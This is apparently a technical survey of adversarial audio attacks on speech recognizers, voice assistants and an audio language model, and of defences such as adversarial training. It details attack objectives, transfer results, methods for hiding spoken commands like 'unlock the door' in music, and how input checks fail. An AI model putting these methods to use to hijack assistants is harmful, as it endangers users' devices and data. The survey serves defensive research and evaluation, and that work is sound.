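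In one test, fine-tuning on more data gave a model little extra protection against attacks that carry over from its base model. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the WER on clean speech fell steadily, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points and remained at about 82%. This result covers one language and a single pass through the data, but 1,000 hours is a large amount of transcribed speech for most companies.

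The attacks were untargeted, and the researchers did not test whether a chosen command carries over from a base model to a fine-tuned one. The figures of 43% to 81% for models with the same wav2vec 2.0 base suggest that much of a command might carry over. But these are shares of correct characters, and a voice assistant needs the right words to carry out a command. The attacks also used digital files, with a separate perturbation for each recording, so they provide little evidence about sound played through a loudspeaker. The researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure random variation, although the effect is large and appears in all twelve combinations.

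The attacker in these tests also knew which base model the company had used. With a wrong guess, the attack could fail. Wong and Shen's muting sounds did not carry over between two sizes of Whisper, although those sounds had to work on any recording, which is harder to achieve. But there are only a few popular base models, and an attacker could make a file for each or use several of them to build one attack. The recognizer's mistakes might also reveal its base, since subtitle credits are a typical Whisper error. A company that doesn't name its base model makes an attack less certain to work, but it shouldn't rely on the attacker guessing wrong.

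### Shared encoders

Some companies reuse only part of a public recognizer. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that answers spoken questions, passes the output of a Whisper-large-v3 encoder to a large language model. A company could build a similar system with a private language model and an encoder that anyone can download.

In December 2025 Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested whether access to the encoder is enough for a targeted attack. They used a text-to-speech program to speak a command, such as "unlock the door", and recorded the encoder's output for it. They then looked for a perturbation that makes the encoder produce nearly the same output for any recording. Their loss compares the two outputs frame by frame:

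loss = (1/L) Σ (over frames t = 1 … L) (1 − cos(a_t, b_t))

Here a_t is the encoder's output for the perturbed recording at frame t, b_t is its output for the spoken command, and L is the number of frames. The loss is zero when every pair of vectors points in the same direction. Computing the loss requires no gradients from the language model. The language model receives input close to what it would receive if a person had spoken the command.

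The researchers made one perturbation for each command and added it to 1,000 recordings from each of three collections they had not used to create it. On average, "unlock the door" succeeded 92.6% of the time, "I will delete your data" 91.5%, and the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" 72.8%, counting alternative spellings of the name. Random noise with the same maximum amplitude never worked.

By "transfer", Ziv and colleagues mean that the perturbations work on new speakers and recordings. They did not try them on a second model. Their experiment therefore shows that hiding the language model gives little protection if the attacker has the exact encoder, but not that a perturbation made on the public Whisper encoder would work on every product that uses a version of it.

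If a company uses the public encoder unchanged, the attacker has white-box access to that part of the system, and the main uncertainty is how the private language model will respond. If the company fine-tunes the encoder, the attacker must rely on transfer from the public version. *TransferBreaker* suggests that errors would carry over well, but there is no comparable measurement for commands.

### Choosing which substitute models to test

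A company can't test its recognizer against every model that an attacker might use as a substitute. Cox and Bunzel propose choosing a few by how similar they are to the target, measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The company runs the same inputs through both networks. For each network, it records how similar the internal activity is between every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two sets of similarities and returns a score between 0 and 1.

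The company would then pick at least one substitute with a high score and one with a low score, preferably using five or more in total. Attacks built on similar models should be the most dangerous, while those built on dissimilar models may reveal weaknesses that the others miss. Cox and Bunzel suggest example thresholds of at least 0.55 for a similar model and at most 0.35 for a dissimilar one. The company would estimate its overall risk by regression from the attacks' success rates.

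This proposal includes no experiments. Its thresholds come from image classifiers, most of which have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57, and no evidence shows that they suit speech recognizers. Recognizers that share a base might all score far above 0.55, and then the threshold wouldn't help to rank them.

Adversarial audio can transfer between two self-supervised models much better in one direction than in the other. In Olivier and colleagues' tests, attacks made on HuBERT Large reached 59% on Data2Vec Base, measured by characters, while attacks in the opposite direction reached only 15%. A single similarity score such as CKA cannot predict both results, because it is the same whichever model is the substitute. HuBERT Large was the best substitute overall, and wav2vec 2.0 was a better substitute when its self-supervised training had used more data. A defender should therefore consider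 how good a substitute each model is in general, as well as how much it resembles the target.

The defender also has an advantage over the attacker because it has access to both models. It can compute the gradients of its own recognizer and of any public one, and measure the angle between them. More simply, it can attack each popular public model and send the adversarial files to its own recognizer, much as *TransferBreaker* did. If the defender built its recognizer on a public model, it already knows which substitute to test first.

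Such a test can show that a recognizer is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because an attacker may use a model the company didn't try, or a better method on a model it did try. For example, without dropout, Olivier and colleagues' attack would have made the self-supervised models look far safer than they were.

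## Attacks on commercial services without any query

Between about 2019 and 2024, researchers tested attacks on commercial recognizers that required neither the target's weights nor any queries to it. Some attacks corrupted transcripts by exploiting features of speech that many recognizers rely on. Others used the researchers' own models to hide commands in harmless audio. The most successful attack, from 2024, reportedly worked for every command on every service tested, but each command had several chances to succeed.

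### Removing the faint parts of speech

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, corrupt speech by removing faint components that people ignore, because they suspected that recognizers rely on them. The title comes from a recognizer that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

The attack first splits the recording into frequencies with a discrete Fourier transform:

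F_k = Σ (over n = 0 … N − 1) x_n · exp(−2πi · k · n / N)

Here x_n is the nth of N audio samples, and the size of F_k shows how strongly frequency k is present. The attacker sets every component below a threshold to zero and converts the rest back into a waveform. The transcript stays correct if the threshold is too low, but people can't understand the speech either if it is too high. The attacker therefore looks for the lowest threshold that causes an error, halving the search range with each of at most 15 tries.

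The search needs no gradients, but it needs a recognizer to show when the transcript changes. In the main experiments, that recognizer was the target itself. To avoid querying the target, the attacker runs the search on another recognizer and sends the target only the result.

Around 2019, the researchers tested recordings of 1,000 common English words on five recognizers, including Facebook's Wit and two from Google. The attack could make each recognizer mistranscribe at least 85% of the words while the researchers still judged the audio intelligible. White noise changed Google's transcript for only 35% of 100 words, even though it reduced the sound quality to 1.06 on a standard telephone scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (high quality).

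Damaging one speech sound can also cause errors in the words around it. When the researchers discarded half the components of one phoneme, about 31 milliseconds of sound, they estimated that two of the next ten words would be wrong on one of Google's models and seven on Wit. Vowels were the most vulnerable. In one example, Google's model transcribed "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple".

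The evidence that attacks work without queries is weaker. Abdullah and colleagues report transfer probabilities of 3% to 87% between different recognizers, but they counted a file made on one model as transferable if its distortion was at least the average that had fooled the second model. Some words need more distortion than others, so a file could meet this threshold and still not fool the second model. The probabilities were highest, at 42% to 87%, for files made on Google's telephone model, which was hard to fool and therefore required more distortion.

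In a listening test, 61 people transcribed a one-minute telephone conversation with some parts altered. Their average accuracy was 90% on the altered parts and 98% on the rest. The researchers call this difference insignificant because its p-value, 0.024, is above the threshold of 0.01 they had chosen in advance, but it would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The test measured whether people could follow the speech, and they may have done so while noticing that something was wrong.

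The attack can't produce a chosen command, but it suits someone who wants to corrupt a telephone transcript and can't see the output. The researchers therefore also sent successful files through a mobile network. The version of the attack that removes frequencies survived this better than a second version, which splits the sound into components derived from the recording itself.

### Rebuilding a command on a local model

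A voice assistant gives an attacker even less access than an online service, since it may have no interface for sending files. Zheng and colleagues, who developed Occam for online services, designed NI-Occam (for "non-interactive") for this case.

NI-Occam borrows from model inversion, a technique that uses a model's gradients to reconstruct what a typical input for a given output looks like. The attacker plays a spoken command to a local copy of Kaldi and notes the sequence of sound labels, y, that it produces. The attacker then changes a harmless recording, x, until Kaldi produces the same labels:

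minimise J(z + x\*, y), subject to ‖x\* − x‖∞ < ε

J is the loss, x\* is the altered recording, and ε limits the change to any one sample. The attack adds loud random noise, z, which changes at every step and gradually fades. At first the noise drowns out most of the harmless recording, so the optimisation has to rebuild the parts of the command that recognition depends on. Without the noise, the optimisation could probably succeed with tiny adjustments that only work on Kaldi.

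In 2021, Zheng and colleagues tested ten commands on each of five assistants. They placed a small loudspeaker about 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory and played each file up to three times. For comparison, they mixed the spoken command directly into the harmless recording.

| Assistant | NI-Occam, commands that worked | NI-Occam, SNR | Simple mix at 7 dB, commands that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
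| Siri (iPhone 11) | 6 of 10 | 9.8 dB | 5 of 10 |
| iFlytek (iPhone 11) | 6 of 10 | 9.1 dB | 1 of 10 |
| Cortana (Samsung C9) | 6 of 10 | 9.6 dB | 1 of 10 |
| Google Assistant (Nokia 7 Plus) | 4 of 10 | 10.4 dB | 1 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo (first generation) | 4 of 10 | 9.4 dB | 2 of 10 |

Overall, NI-Occam succeeded with 26 of 50 commands (52%) at an average SNR of 9.65 dB, while the simple mix succeeded with ten. The two had almost equal success on Siri, so NI-Occam's main benefit there was disguising the command. After one hearing, 37 volunteers could make out over half of the command in 84% to 88% of cases for the simple mix and 4% to 12% for NI-Occam. They still noticed speech in 26% to 32% of NI-Occam's files.

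A larger test with 60 commands gave a success rate of 71.7%. When the researchers moved the loudspeaker to 50 centimetres and played the files in a noisy café, success on Siri and the Echo fell to 20%. They changed the distance and the noise together, so it isn't clear which lowered the success rate more.

### Optimising on several recognizers at once

NI-Occam uses only Kaldi models, but the target may have a quite different design. For ZQ-Attack, Fang and colleagues chose four small open recognizers as substitute models. Two use convolutional networks, which are good at picking out local patterns in a spectrogram, and two use Transformers, which can relate distant moments in a recording.

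The attack begins with a text-to-speech recording of the command, c, and mixes it into a song, x, as quietly as the substitute models allow. It looks for

the smallest μ for which f(x + μ · c) = t for every substitute model f

where μ is the volume of the command and t is its text. It also tries different starting times, because a louder passage of the song may hide the command better.

The attack then refines this mixture using gradients from each substitute model in turn, in a new random order each round. For each model, it averages the gradients for the current perturbation and for the versions just adjusted for the earlier models. This makes the adjustments less specific to any one model. The perturbation can be louder where the song is louder. The attack saves a copy whenever all four substitutes transcribe the result as the command. The process takes about ten minutes on one consumer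 graphics card.

| Target | Delivery | Commands that worked | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | file | 10 of 10 | 22.4 dB |
| Tencent | file | 10 of 10 | 23.5 dB |
| Alibaba | file | 10 of 10 | 21.2 dB |
| OpenAI's Whisper service | file | 10 of 10 | 20.6 dB |
| 16 open recognizers | file | 10 of 10 on each | 19.7 dB |
| Siri (iPhone 13) and Alexa (Echo Dot) | loudspeaker | 10 of 10 on each | 15.8 dB |

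Another 20 commands, hidden in a single song, also worked on all four online services. Fang and colleagues ran Occam on these services too. It succeeded with all ten of the original commands, but its average SNR was only 12.54 dB after 30,000 queries per command. ZQ-Attack used no queries, and its perturbations had about a ninth of the power of Occam's, relative to the signal.

### What "100%" counts

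The 100% success rate is the share of commands for which at least one adversarial file worked. A file works only if the transcript matches the command exactly, apart from capital letters. But on Siri and Alexa, each command had up to 30 chances, because the researchers made ten files for it and played each up to three times.

On average, 6.6 of the ten files worked, so an attacker who picked one at random and played it up to three times would have succeeded about two-thirds of the time. An attacker who has never queried the device can't know which files will work. Trying them in turn amounts to querying the target, although a few attempts would fall far short of most query limits.

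The same distinction applies to the 16 open recognizers. Fang and colleagues report a transfer rate for each, defined as the share of files that fooled all four substitute models and then also fooled the target. The average was 65.19%, but the rate varied widely:

| Open recognizer | Share of files that transferred |
|---|---|
| Jasper | 25% |
| QuartzNet | 22% |
| Citrinet (medium, large) | 16%, 38% |
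| ContextNet (medium, large) | 50%, 56% |
| Conformer-CTC (medium, large, extra large) | 98%, 92%, 90% |
| Conformer-Transducer (medium, large, extra large) | 99%, 69%, 63% |
| Whisper (average of four sizes) | about 82% |

Success rates for some commands were much lower than these averages. Only 2.58% of the files for "send a text" worked on the medium Citrinet model, but the command still counts as a success in the 100% figure.

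Ten of the 16 targets are also larger versions of the four substitute models, which makes the good results on the Conformer models less surprising. The results on Whisper are better evidence that a command can carry over to an unrelated recognizer, because Whisper has a different design and training data. In a separate test on Whisper large-v3, all ten commands worked at an average SNR of 23.49 dB.

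OpenAI's service was less secret than the other three online services because it ran Whisper large-v2, which anyone could download. Fang and colleagues treated it as a black box, but a real attacker could have computed its gradients directly. The attacks on Azure, Tencent and Alibaba are therefore stronger tests of secrecy.

Ten commands is a small sample. An attack that worked for 74% of all commands would still succeed with ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The 20 extra commands help, because an attack that worked for about 90% of commands would be similarly unlikely to succeed with all 30. All 30 are short English phrases, so the results don't show how well the attack would work with a long sentence, such as an instruction to transfer a particular sum to a particular person.

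### Why these commands carry over

Earlier targeted attacks developed on a single model often failed to transfer to other models at all. ZQ-Attack's use of several substitute models only partly explains its success, because an average of 81.25% of commands still worked when Fang and colleagues used just one. Two substitutes raised this average to 98.75%, and four raised it to 100%. Using four instead of one also made the perturbation fainter, improving the SNR by 5.35 dB.

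The attack probably succeeds largely because it starts from a spoken command. The perturbation begins as real speech at low volume, and one term in the loss keeps pushing it towards the sound of the command by penalizing the difference between the MFCCs of the adversarial file and those of the spoken command. Without this term, 4 of the 160 combinations of command and open recognizer failed. As with Chen and colleagues' louder files, a good recognizer may simply be detecting the spoken command in the audio.

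Fang and colleagues found some support for this. Recognizers with lower WERs on ordinary speech tended to have higher transfer rates, and the researchers suggest that better recognizers pick up fainter signals. But among the Conformer models, which are related to two of the substitutes, transfer rates fell as the models became larger and more accurate.

If this explanation is right, keeping the model secret offers little protection against these attacks. The attacker needs to know how the command sounds and how faint it can be before recognizers in general miss it, and can learn both from open models.

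### What people heard, and from how close

Listeners noticed ZQ-Attack's perturbations even at an SNR of 20 dB. In the test, 38 people heard ten adversarial files and ten unaltered songs, first through a laptop speaker and then through noise-cancelling headphones.

| | Laptop speaker | Headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded normal | 13% | 6% |
| Sounded noisy | 72% | 48% |
| Contained speech | 15% | 46% |
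| Command recognised after one hearing | 3% | 15% |
| Command recognised after two hearings | 4% | 23% |

The participants called about 92% of the unaltered songs normal, so they could tell them from the altered ones. Their headphone results may overstate what a new listener would notice, because they had already heard the same files through the speaker. They were also listening for problems, while someone talking over background music might ignore a little noise.

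The attack was therefore much better at hiding the words of the command than at hiding that something was wrong. That may be enough in a noisy place, or for a file sent straight to an online service without anyone playing it. It is less useful in a quiet room, where the assistant's reply could also reveal the attack.

The loudspeaker tests also favoured the attack because the researchers put the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office. This setup resembled a phone playing music beside a smart speaker more than a television across the room. At one metre, the direct sound from the loudspeaker has about a hundredth of the power it has at 10 centimetres. The attacker can turn up the volume, but echoes matter more at that distance, and anyone in the room hears the louder music.

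Fang and colleagues repeated NI-Occam under the same conditions. It succeeded with four of ten commands on Siri and five on Alexa, at an average SNR of 8.38 dB. ZQ-Attack worked for about twice as many commands with less than a fifth of the perturbation power relative to the signal.

### Checking the file that arrives

An operator can still check the finished file when it arrives. Fang and colleagues tried four such checks on the online services. Smoothing the waveform or reducing its sampling rate stopped at most one of the ten commands on any service. Another check relies on the fact that many perturbations stop working when the audio is cut. It compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript, and it stopped none of the commands.

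The fourth check sends the recording to several recognizers and rejects it if their transcripts differ. It relies on audio that fools one recognizer failing to fool the others. All ten commands still got through with two, three or four recognizers, because ZQ-Attack selects files that fool several models. But a command again counted as a success if any of its files worked, so the checks may have stopped many of the files.

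Comparing the partial and full transcripts was also nearly useless for detecting the attack that removes faint parts of speech. Abdullah and colleagues scored how well this comparison separated altered from ordinary recordings at 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Many recordings, and speaker recognition

AdvDDoS, a zero-query attack from 2023, uses one perturbation for many recordings, so the attacker does not need a separate search for each one. Query prices might have deterred attackers mainly when they needed those separate searches.

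Similar attacks exist on speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking instead of what they say. Abdullah and colleagues trained Microsoft's service to recognise 20 voices and then removed the faint components from single phonemes. Altering one phoneme was often not enough to avoid identification, and they estimated that an attacker would need to alter about one phoneme in every eight words.

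Passing as a chosen person is harder. Zheng and colleagues tried 200 files from an earlier attack, FakeBob, on each of several speaker recognition tests. None passed as the intended person on Microsoft's service, and two did on a service from the Chinese company Jingdong. The researchers suspect that Microsoft's updates had stopped the files from transferring. QFA2SR (2023), a later attack of this kind, uses no queries. Like ZQ-Attack, it combines several substitute models to make its audio transfer better.

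### Newer versions of the services

The companies have since replaced the recognizers in these tests, and Microsoft has retired Cortana, so the results describe services from about 2019 to 2024. Fang and colleagues emailed the affected companies about the weakness.

The repeat of NI-Occam gives some idea of how well such attacks keep working over time. Between the 2021 and 2024 papers, the number of successful commands out of ten fell from six to four on Siri and rose from four to five on Amazon's assistant. These changes could easily be due to chance, and the two papers tested different models of phone and smart speaker. The repeat was also not fully independent, since five researchers worked on both papers.

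If an update to the service stops an attacker's audio files from working, ZQ-Attack can generate new ones from the same substitute models, with no new information from the service. But the attacker must query the service to learn whether the old files have stopped working or whether the new ones are any better.

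## How adversarial training is applied to speech recognition

Adversarial training teaches the recognizer to transcribe perturbed recordings correctly. It might therefore stop an attacker who builds adversarial audio entirely on other models, which secrecy and query limits don't do. The method comes from image classification, and some of the early work on speech tested it only on noisy recordings or against weak attacks. In a 2022 test against an attacker who knew the defence, it prevented many errors, but the best version still had a word error rate of 25%.

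### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training recordings as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the loss on the worst perturbation of each recording:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over pairs of a recording x and its correct transcript y, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any audio sample. The inner step (max) is an untargeted white-box attack on the current model, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer step (min) adjusts the weights so that the model transcribes the attacked recording correctly. The attack then has to start again, because a perturbation found for the old weights may not be the worst one for the new weights. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues,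 2022) applies this objective to speech.

For small perturbations, the inner maximum has a simple form. The worst perturbation moves every sample by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so, as *TransferBreaker* derives,

max L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

where the last term adds up the absolute values of the gradient. Adversarial training therefore works roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients. The damage from a transferred perturbation also depends on the size of the target's gradient, so the penalty should help against attackers who use a substitute model too. The formula becomes unreliable for larger perturbations, so developers usually take several gradient steps instead of one. Even then, they train on the worst perturbation the attack happens to find, which may not be the worst that exists.

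### One step of training

For a recognizer with CTC output, one step of training goes as follows.

1. The software takes a small batch of recordings with their transcripts and sets a bound ε for each recording.
2. It runs projected gradient descent, for example with ten gradient steps, to raise the CTC loss of the correct transcript. The weights stay the same throughout.
3. It fixes δ, runs the network on the perturbed recording once more, and updates the weights to lower the loss for the correct transcript. Usually it also trains on the clean recording.

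If a perturbation only delays a letter by one frame, other alignments still spell the word and the CTC loss hardly rises. To turn "dinner" into "diner", the perturbation has to suppress the blank between the two groups of n in every likely alignment. The inner step of adversarial training searches for such perturbations, and the outer step trains the network to keep the blank.

For a model that decodes token by token, such as Whisper, training software normally computes the loss by giving the decoder the correct earlier tokens, even where the decoder would have chosen others. Suppose a perturbation changes the first word of the transcript "please close the door" to "police". In use, the decoder predicts the second word from "police", but in training it predicts it from "please". The inner step can therefore underestimate the damage, and the decoder isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

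Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, used this dependence to strengthen the attack. They noticed that disrupting the decoder at one point could cause errors in the words that followed, and that summing the loss over a whole sentence might obscure such local disruptions. Their attack instead computes a separate gradient for each short window of tokens, scales the gradients to the same size and adds them.

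### The bound and the share of clean audio

If the bound on the perturbation is too small, an attacker can fool the model with a perturbation slightly louder than those used in training. If the bound is too large, the perturbation starts to mask the words, and the model has to learn from recordings that even a person might mishear.

*TransferBreaker* scales the bound with the loudness of each recording. For an SNR of at least 27 dB, no sample may change by more than √(P / 10^2.7), where P is the recording's average power. That is about 1/22 of the recording's typical (root-mean-square) amplitude. Joshi and colleagues instead drew the bound at random between 0.0001 and 0.02, where 1 is the loudest possible sample. They sampled it logarithmically, so that training included as many very faint perturbations as fairly strong ones.

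Developers also differ on how much clean audio to include. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, trained on each batch twice, first clean and then perturbed. *TransferBreaker* adds the clean and adversarial losses but gives the adversarial loss four times the weight. Kürzinger and colleagues trained normally for five epochs (passes through the data), then added adversarial copies with a probability of 5% for another five. Joshi and colleagues' objective contains no clean audio, but they started from a fully trained recognizer and used a tenth of the original learning rate. None of these studies compares the methods under the same conditions.

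### Why speech is harder than images

An image classifier makes one decision per picture, often among ten or a thousand classes, while Whisper chooses among more than 50,000 tokens for each token in a sentence. If each of 25 tokens is transcribed correctly under attack 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sentence is correct only 60% of the time. *TransferBreaker* argues that reducing a model's sensitivity to every possible perturbation is too broad a goal for such a complex task and can constrain the model too much.

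A five-second recording also has 80,000 samples to perturb, 26 times as many values as a small colour image. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) cites earlier work that found adversarial training left many blind spots in high-dimensional data. Recordings vary in length, so a limit on the total energy of a perturbation would be stricter for a long recording than for a short one. An attack may also change the length of the transcript by adding words, deleting them or silencing the recognizer, and the model has to resist all three.

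Finally, researchers have no agreed measure of what people can hear. Image researchers have a similar problem with what people can see, but in audio, louder sounds can also mask quieter ones. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, 2021) ran Qin and colleagues' masking attack on a Transformer recognizer and initially allowed changes of up to 0.75 per sample. That is nearly 40 times the largest bound in Joshi and colleagues' training. A model can therefore be robust within its training bound but vulnerable to larger perturbations that are not necessarily easier to hear.

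These difficulties can stop the training from working at all. Joshi and colleagues report that full adversarial training of speech recognizers has convergence problems, so they fine-tuned a trained model instead.

### The cost in passes

Nearly all the computing in training goes into running the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch. Adversarial training with ten inner steps and one weight update needs 11 pairs, so a training run that normally takes a week would take about 11 weeks on the same hardware. Training on the clean recordings as well raises this to 12 pairs per batch.

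Fine-tuning keeps the computation for adversarial training manageable. *TransferBreaker* trained its models on about 30 hours of speech for four epochs, or 120 hours of audio in total. With ten inner steps, each example takes 11 passes instead of one, which makes this equivalent to 1,320 hours. Joshi and colleagues' original recognizer trained on 960 hours of speech for 20 epochs, or 19,200 hours in total, which would be equivalent to over 211,000 hours with ten inner steps. They used adversarial training only in fine-tuning, with seven inner steps.

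Developers can also compute the adversarial recordings once and store them. Joshi and colleagues did this for one of their defences, using attacks of up to 200 steps, and say that running such attacks during training could have taken months. But stored perturbations target the model as it was before training, so they become outdated as the weights change.

The cheapest option is to take a single inner step, the fast gradient sign method:

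δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The backward pass that updates the weights on clean audio can also compute this gradient, so training on both the clean and the perturbed batch takes only about two forward and two backward passes. Kürzinger and colleagues' method takes more computation because every window needs its own backward pass, which means about 20 for a sentence of 40 tokens with their settings. They used it on few batches, which limited the total computation.

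### What a single step misses

Single-step attacks can be much weaker than attacks that take many steps. When Joshi and colleagues attacked their undefended recognizer with changes of up to 0.01 per sample, one step raised the word error rate from 4.5% to 11.6%, seven steps raised it to 63.6%, and 500 steps raised it to 97.8%. Training only on single-step perturbations may therefore never expose a model to anything close to the worst case.

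A model trained on single-step adversarial examples may learn to recognise the correct transcript from the perturbation itself, because the perturbation depends on the transcript in a simple and predictable way. This problem, called label leaking, lets the model do well on single-step examples without becoming more robust. To avoid it, Kürzinger and colleagues computed the perturbation from the model's own transcript instead of the correct one. They also varied the perturbation size, ε, at random so that the model would not adapt to a single size.

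### From noise robustness to real attacks

In a 2018 study, Sun and colleagues used single-step adversarial examples to make a recognizer's training data more varied. They wanted the recognizer to cope better with noise and poor microphones, not to stop attackers. Their recognizer had an older design in which a neural network labels each frame with a speech sound and a separate statistical model assembles the words. They perturbed the spectrogram instead of the waveform.

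On Aurora-4, a standard test of read newspaper text with added noise, the average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the gain came from recordings with both noise and channel distortion, where the WER fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean recordings, the WER rose from 3.21% to 3.51%. On a second test, with recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets, it fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

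They then added teacher-student training, in which a teacher model learns from clean recordings and a student model is trained on noisy versions of the same speech to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output. This alone brought the Aurora-4 average to 9.70%, and adding adversarial examples lowered it to 8.50%. When the researchers kept the perturbations the same size but used random signs instead of the gradient's, the average was 9.48%, hardly better than with teacher-student training alone. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the perturbation, as the min-max argument would lead us to expect.

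The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) lists Sun and colleagues' 23% relative reduction in word error rate (from 11.05% to 8.50%) under defences against adversarial attacks. But Sun and colleagues never attacked the trained models, so the result is evidence of robustness to noise. Training with adversarial examples but no teacher model gave a relative reduction of only 14%.

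Kürzinger and colleagues tested adversarially trained models under attack. Their recognizer has one encoder that feeds both a CTC layer and a token-by-token decoder, and they trained it on over 200 hours of recorded talks. Under a single-step attack, the word error rate (WER) was 89% to 92% for the ordinary model, depending on the decoding settings, and 57% to 65% for the adversarially trained ones. The paper's conclusion gives 55% as the WER after adversarial training, but the lowest in its detailed results is 56.8%. On unaltered talks, adversarial training lowered the best WER from 18.3% to 16.5%.

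These results probably overstate the benefit of adversarial training. The ordinary model came from a published toolkit and had 50 million weights, while the adversarially trained models had 14 million and a different design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. The attack was also the same single-step kind that the models had trained on, and the paper does not state whether the researchers recomputed it for each defended model. Finally, they attacked the spectrogram directly. A spectrogram of this kind discards information, so a perturbed one can't simply be converted back into a sound that an attacker could play.

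In 2021 Żelasko and colleagues decided against adversarial training, arguing that it needs careful tuning and can fail against attacks not seen in training. They instead tested ways of cleaning the audio, including a vocoder, a network that rebuilds speech from its spectrogram and may remove the perturbation. Under the masking attack, the unprotected DeepSpeech 2 model had a WER of 102%. Training the model on noisy audio and adding the vocoder reduced this to 37%, but it rose to 98% when the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder. Even then, the model mostly did not output the attacker's chosen sentence.

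A year later, several of the same researchers, led by Joshi, turned to adversarial training. In their tests, the attacker had full knowledge of every defence and used up to 500 gradient steps to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence for 100 recordings of read English. They also tested a denoiser, a network meant to remove the perturbation before recognition. The table shows the results for changes of up to 0.01 per sample. The last column compares the output with the attacker's sentence, so a higher number is better for the defender. All versions except the first also add a little random noise to the input.

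| Version | WER, clean | WER, attacked | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.5% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Random noise only | 4.8% | 101.4% | 16.4% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned recognizer | 5.0% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Denoiser and recognizer fine-tuned together | 5.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Both attacked, only the denoiser fine-tuned | 5.7% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

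Adversarial fine-tuning was far better at blocking the attacker's chosen sentence than at preserving the correct transcription. The denoiser trained on stored attacks barely helped, because the attacker could compute gradients through it, as with the vocoder. The same denoiser became the best defence once the researchers trained it on new attacks against the whole system. They kept the recognizer's weights fixed during this training so that it wouldn't overfit to adversarial audio.

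The perturbations in this test were fairly loud. Assuming speech has a typical amplitude of 0.06, changing every sample by the full 0.01 would give an SNR of about 16 dB. With perturbations a tenth as large and seven steps, the fine-tuned recognizer had a WER of 5.9%, compared with 25.9% for the undefended one.

The protection did not extend far beyond the training conditions. The fine-tuned recognizer was trained on seven-step attacks. With changes of up to 0.01, its WER was 40.4% against seven-step attacks and 68.8% against 500-step attacks. With changes of up to 0.1, five times the largest bound in training, it did slightly worse than the undefended model, and its output differed from the attacker's sentence by only 10%. Changes that large are very easy to hear, so this weakness matters mainly for recordings that nobody listens to.

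### Training on ordinary noise and reverberation

Many developers already train on recordings with added noise and echoes. This takes far less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't require generating adversarial examples during training, so it would be useful if it also protected against adversarial audio.

Żelasko and colleagues trained both of their recognizers with random noise. On the Transformer, this cut the word error rate (WER) under a single-step attack from 65.3% to 25.4% at changes of up to 0.01, but raised the clean WER from 4.4% to 5.6%. It helped much less against the masking attack. The Transformer's WER measured against the attacker's sentence rose only from 4.0% to 12.6%, so its output still closely matched that sentence. On DeepSpeech 2, this WER rose from 5.1% to 82.6%, so the command failed, but the recognizer still didn't recover the correct transcript.

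Noise training can also support randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise to each incoming recording. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on speech with added noise of the same strength as the defence would later use, because a recognizer that can't cope with the noise makes more mistakes on ordinary speech.

The most systematic comparison is by Pizzi and colleagues, who trained four recognizers on 100 hours of read English in three ways: with unaltered recordings, with small speed changes, and with speed changes plus background noise and reverberation. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each model with full access to its weights and up to 3,000 steps per recording. Their signal-to-noise ratio is an average over short frames, so it isn't comparable with the other ratios in the literature on these attacks.

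| Recognizer | Attack success: unaltered / speed / speed, noise and reverberation | SNR for the same three |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% / 99.6% / 100% | 18.5 / 14.1 / 18.3 dB |
| CRDNN, 5,000 tokens | 88.3% / 86.0% / 74.0% | 9.3 / 9.5 / 6.7 dB |
| CRDNN, 1,000 tokens | 98.3% / 99.6% / 96.0% | 19.4 / 18.8 / 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 100% / 100% / 100% | 28.9 / 27.2 / 27.6 dB |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise training improves adversarial robustness. The two CRDNN models became somewhat harder to attack, and the attacker needed a louder perturbation. But even in the best case for the defence, the attack produced the exact target sentence for 74% of recordings, and on the Transformer it always succeeded, typically within about 20 steps. The gains also don't follow a clear pattern. For wav2vec 2.0, training with speed changes alone forced the attacker to use a louder perturbation,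 but adding noise and reverberation removed that advantage.

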